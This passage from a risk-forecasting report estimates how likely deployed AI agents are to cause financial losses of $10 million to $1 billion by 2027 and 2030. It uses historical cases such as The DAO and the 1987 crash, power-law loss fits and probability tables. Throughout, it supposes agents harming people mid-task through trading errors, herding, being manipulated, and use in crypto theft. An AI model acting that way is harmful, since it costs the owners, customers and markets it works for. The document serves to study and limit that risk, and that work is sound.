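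The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. It raised about 11.5 million ether in less than four weeks, and a hacker took about 3.6 million of it 23 days after the sale closed, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”*. The contract paid out withdrawals before updating the investor's balance, so the hacker could withdraw the same money repeatedly. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) reports that the theft was worth roughly $60 million. The Ethereum community rewrote the blockchain in July 2016 to reverse it. Even without the reversal, the theft would not have been a major incident by the definition used here.

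If agents followed the first two technologies, and Robinhood's launch in May 2026 was their take-off, the first major failure would come around the start of 2030. It could come much sooner on a blockchain, as The DAO's did, where one contract can attract a large sum within weeks and anyone can study its code. The timing of the first major failure seems to depend more on how quickly money arrives than on how old the technology is.

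AI agents still manage a much smaller share of the stock market than portfolio insurance did. Portfolio insurance covered 2% to 3% of an American stock market then worth roughly $3 trillion. The $250 million in Robinhood's agentic accounts is about 0.0005% of the value of the S&P 500, a share some 4,000 times smaller.

These three cases were chosen because they failed, which badly biases the result upward. Counting from take-off, they had three failures in about 7.3 years of combined use, or 0.41 a year. At that rate, the chance of a failure within four years is 81%. If nine other technologies had each run for ten years without a major failure, the rate for all twelve would be three in 97 years, and the chance would drop to 12%. Nobody has a good list of such technologies, because people write histories of the ones that failed spectacularly.

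It is also unclear how far the technology was to blame. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) reports that portfolio insurers made about 40% of the futures sales on 19 October 1987 by traders other than market makers. The CFTC put their share of all futures volume that day at 12% to 24%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CFTC Study Fails to Link Index Arbitrage to Crash*. These are shares of different totals, so both could be right. But the SEC thought the strategy had harmed the market in several ways, while the CFTC's acting chairman said the trading records did not fit the theory of a downward spiral. *High-Frequency Trading* (Congressional Research Service, 2014) notes that the official inquiry into the 2010 crash found that high-speed trading did not cause it but may have made it worse. Both cases are therefore weaker evidence of a technology's own failure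 than the table suggests.

Warnings are no better a guide to timing. A week before the 1987 crash, the Wall Street Journal reported fears that portfolio insurance "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks". Carlson quotes the article as one sign of concern at the time. The warning was right, but nobody has counted the similar articles that were not followed by a crash, so we don't know how often such warnings are right.

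### How large the first incident would be

Financial losses are heavy-tailed, so the mean is a poor guide to their size. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) puts the mean loss from attacks on bridges at $148 million and the median at $3.5 million. Across all the DeFi losses in Bundi's data, the mean is $8.8 million and the median is $0.5 million.

The earlier extrapolation from small losses used a power law with a rough value of α. The standard way to estimate α from n losses above a minimum size m is

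α = n ÷ Σ ln(xᵢ ÷ m)

where xᵢ is the size of each loss. The four program faults above $10 million give 4 ÷ 7.8, or about 0.5, slightly below the 0.6 obtained earlier from counts alone. The 13 DeFi thefts of at least $100 million, at their initially reported values, give about 1.4.

Under the power law, a loss that exceeds $100 million has an even chance of exceeding $100 million × 2^(1/α) and a 10^(−α) chance of exceeding $1 billion. Bundi reports a related tail measure, ξ, which is roughly 1/α for very large losses.

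| Losses used | α | Median loss among those over $100 million | Share of those over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program faults (4) | 0.5 | $400 million | 32% |
| DeFi bridges (Bundi) | 0.5 | $370 million | 29% |
| Bank operational losses (quoted by Bundi) | 0.7 to 1.2 | $180 million to $260 million | 7% to 19% |
| DeFi lending (Bundi) | 1.3 | $170 million | 5% |
| DeFi thefts over $100 million (13) | 1.4 | $165 million | 4% |

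If an agent causes a major incident, the loss will probably be between $100 million and $400 million. A loss above $1 billion is possible but much less likely.

All of these fits are fragile. Bundi's estimates rest on 20 to 51 large losses for each kind of service, and removing the largest lending loss raises α for lending from 1.3 to 2.9. A lognormal curve, which has a thinner tail at extreme sizes, fits Bundi's data about as well as the chosen curve. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) presents a test result of p < 0.001 as support for a power law among 601 blockchain exploits, but in the usual version of that test, such a small value is evidence against the fit. The paper's more useful finding is that fewer than 50 of the exploits account for about 80% of the money lost.

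The power law also does not limit losses to the money an agent can reach. Without such a limit, Bundi's model gave a yearly loss from bridges, to be exceeded only once in a thousand years, of 673 times the money all bridges held. Capping each loss at the largest single service's funds reduced this to a third of the money held. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, similarly found that the largest possible loss from thefts of personal data rose faster than the size of the organisation. For agents, the cap rules out a $1 billion loss confined to Robinhood's present accounts, but not one at a large bank or exchange.

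Low liquidity limits how much an agent can sell, but it doesn't always limit its owner's losses. On 19 October 1987, the leading portfolio insurance firm sold about $250 million of futures but needed to sell at least three times as much to protect its customers. The lack of buyers reduced the firm's pressure on the market and left its customers with larger losses.

Finally, losses are limited if someone can stop or reverse the transaction. Elem and Talmon found that, on blockchains, people holding emergency keys typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, while committees took 60 to 90 minutes. After thieves stole about $220 million from Cetus in 2025, operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million, which reduced the loss to about $58 million, well below the $100 million threshold.

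Such freezes can also fail. After the Balancer theft, the Sonic blockchain froze a suspected thief's address within two hours, but 78.5% of the money there escaped because the thief had signed approvals that let another address move it. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when an action is irreversible and no reviewer can intercept it, better detection does not reduce the harm, and only preventing the action does. A spending limit enforced outside the agent would therefore protect a crypto wallet better than an alarm.

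### The combined estimate

The table below applies the formula to four ways deployed agents could cause a loss of at least $100 million, and to theft by agents. The agents' shares and failure ratios are judgements made for this report. The past rate for company payments is also a judgement, because no good count of those losses exists.

| Market and route | Past losses a year | Agents' share, 2027 | Average share, 2028–2030 | Failure ratio k | Expected by end of 2027 | Expected by end of 2030 |
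|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto that agents control: error, manipulation | 3 | 0.5% | 2% | 2 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| Company payments and deposits: error, manipulation, runs | 0.2 | 5% | 20% | 2 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Trading firms: error | 0.08 | 2% | 15% | 5 | 0.008 | 0.19 |
| Market-wide crashes: herding, manipulation | 0.19 | 0.5% | 5% | 2 | 0.002 | 0.06 |
| Crypto theft: attack | 3 | 5% | 10% | 1 | 0.15 | 1.05 |

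For crypto, three losses a year is a compromise between the DeFi average of 1.9 and the five large thefts of 2026. In the first row, the share is the part of such large holdings that an agent can move by itself. The rate for crashes includes August 2015, when the loss was probably large enough to count. Trading firms get the highest failure ratio because agents there are compared with well-tested programs that have strict limits. The ratio is lower in payments and crypto, where agents often replace people who also make mistakes and fall for tricks.

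The theft row assumes that thieves keep approving most large thefts themselves.

The estimate uses the earlier counts to scale from $100 million to the other thresholds. Outside crypto, losses of at least $10 million are about four times as common as losses of at least $100 million, and the estimate assumes that losses of at least $1 billion are a quarter as common. For crypto, it uses ten times and one tenth instead. Crypto thefts of $10 million or more have recently occurred about 48 times a year, and those of $1 billion or more about 0.3 times a year.

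The ranges in brackets come from dividing and multiplying the expected number of losses by three. The tables show anything higher than 95% as "over 95%", because several of the inputs could be wrong in the same direction.

**Chance of at least one loss by the end of 2027**

| Market and route | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto that agents control | 26% (10–59%) | 3% (1–9%) | Under 1% |
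| Company payments and deposits | 8% (3–21%) | 2% (1–6%) | Under 1% |
| Trading firms | 3% (1–9%) | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Market-wide crashes | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Any deployed agent | 34% (13–72%) | 6% (2–16%) | 1% (0–3%) |
| Crypto theft by agents | 78% (39% to over 95%) | 14% (5–36%) | 1% (0–4%) |
| All routes | 85% (47% to over 95%) | 19% (7–47%) | 3% (1–7%) |

**Chance of at least one loss by the end of 2030**

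| Market and route | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto that agents control | Over 95% (73% to over 95%) | 32% (12–69%) | 4% (1–11%) |
| Company payments and deposits | 65% (29% to over 95%) | 23% (8–54%) | 6% (2–18%) |
| Trading firms | 53% (22–90%) | 17% (6–43%) | 5% (2–13%) |
| Market-wide crashes | 21% (8–51%) | 6% (2–16%) | 1% (0–4%) |
| Any deployed agent | Over 95% (86% to over 95%) | 59% (26–93%) | 15% (5–39%) |
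| Crypto theft by agents | Over 95% | 65% (30% to over 95%) | 10% (3–27%) |
| All routes | Over 95% | 86% (48% to over 95%) | 24% (9–56%) |

A major incident caused by a deployed agent is therefore unlikely by the end of 2027 and somewhat more likely than not by the end of 2030. The 2030 figure is much less certain because it depends on how quickly companies give agents control of money. Both figures include incidents in which investigators fail to identify the agent's part. If that happened in half of the cases, the chance of a recognised incident by the end of 2030 would be 36% rather than 59%.

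### Which market comes first

If a deployed agent causes a major incident by the end of 2030, the inputs give about a 43% chance that it will involve crypto under the agent's control. The chance is 29% for company payments and deposits, 21% for a trading firm's error and 7% for a market-wide crash. Crypto is the most likely because large losses there are already common and hard to reverse, even though agents' assumed share of the money is small.

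At $1 billion, company payments and trading firms move ahead of crypto in the ranking, partly because of an assumption that losses outside crypto have a heavier tail. That assumption is based on only four program faults, so the ranking at that size is little better than a guess.

Herding ranks last among the causes at every incident size. Agents would need a much larger share of trading before their sales could move a major market, although central bankers have repeatedly warned about herding and the simulations show that it can happen. A crash in a single company's shares, like the one the Emulex hoax caused, could come sooner.

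### What changes the answer most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the chance of a $100 million loss, unless the row gives another threshold.

| Change | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed agents only, no change | 6% | 59% |
| Count thefts by agents | 19% | 86% |
| Agents fail no more often than what they replace | 3% | 32% |
| Agents' shares stay at their 2027 level | 6% | 21% |
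| Agents' shares are twice as high throughout | 11% | 83% |
| Five large crypto losses a year instead of three | 8% | 69% |
| Trading faults at the bottom of their range (0.004 a year) | 5% | 51% |
| Trading faults at the top of their range (0.40 a year) | 9% | 81% |
| Threshold of $10 million | 34% | Over 95% |
| Threshold of $1 billion | 1% | 15% |

Counting thefts triples the estimated probability for 2027, and only changing the threshold has a larger effect. For 2030, the growth of agents' shares matters at least as much. If companies stop giving agents more control after 2027, the 2030 estimate falls from 59% to 21%.

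Readers who disagree with an input can replace it, recalculate that row's expected losses, add up the rows and apply 1 − exp(−total). Someone who believes that companies will always require a person to approve large payments, and that agents will not cause bank runs, would remove the 0.26 for payments and deposits. The total by 2030 would fall from 0.90 to 0.64, and the chance from 59% to 47%.

### Comparison with other forecasts

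The method for unseen events gives a probability of 18% over one year and 42% over four. The estimate here is lower for one year (6%) because few agents can yet lose $100 million, and higher for four years (59%) because it assumes that many more will be able to by then.

Published forecasts cover broader events, so comparing them with the estimate for deployed agents requires guessing finance's share of the risk. Manifold's July 2025 prices for an AI incident with $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths imply a 56% chance of one between 2027 and 2030 if none happens before then. If finance accounts for a fifth of that risk, the chance of a financial incident is 15%, the same as the estimate for deployed agents at that size. If finance accounts for half, the chance is 34%. Because the match depends on the assumed share, it only weakly supports the estimate, although the two are not wildly different.
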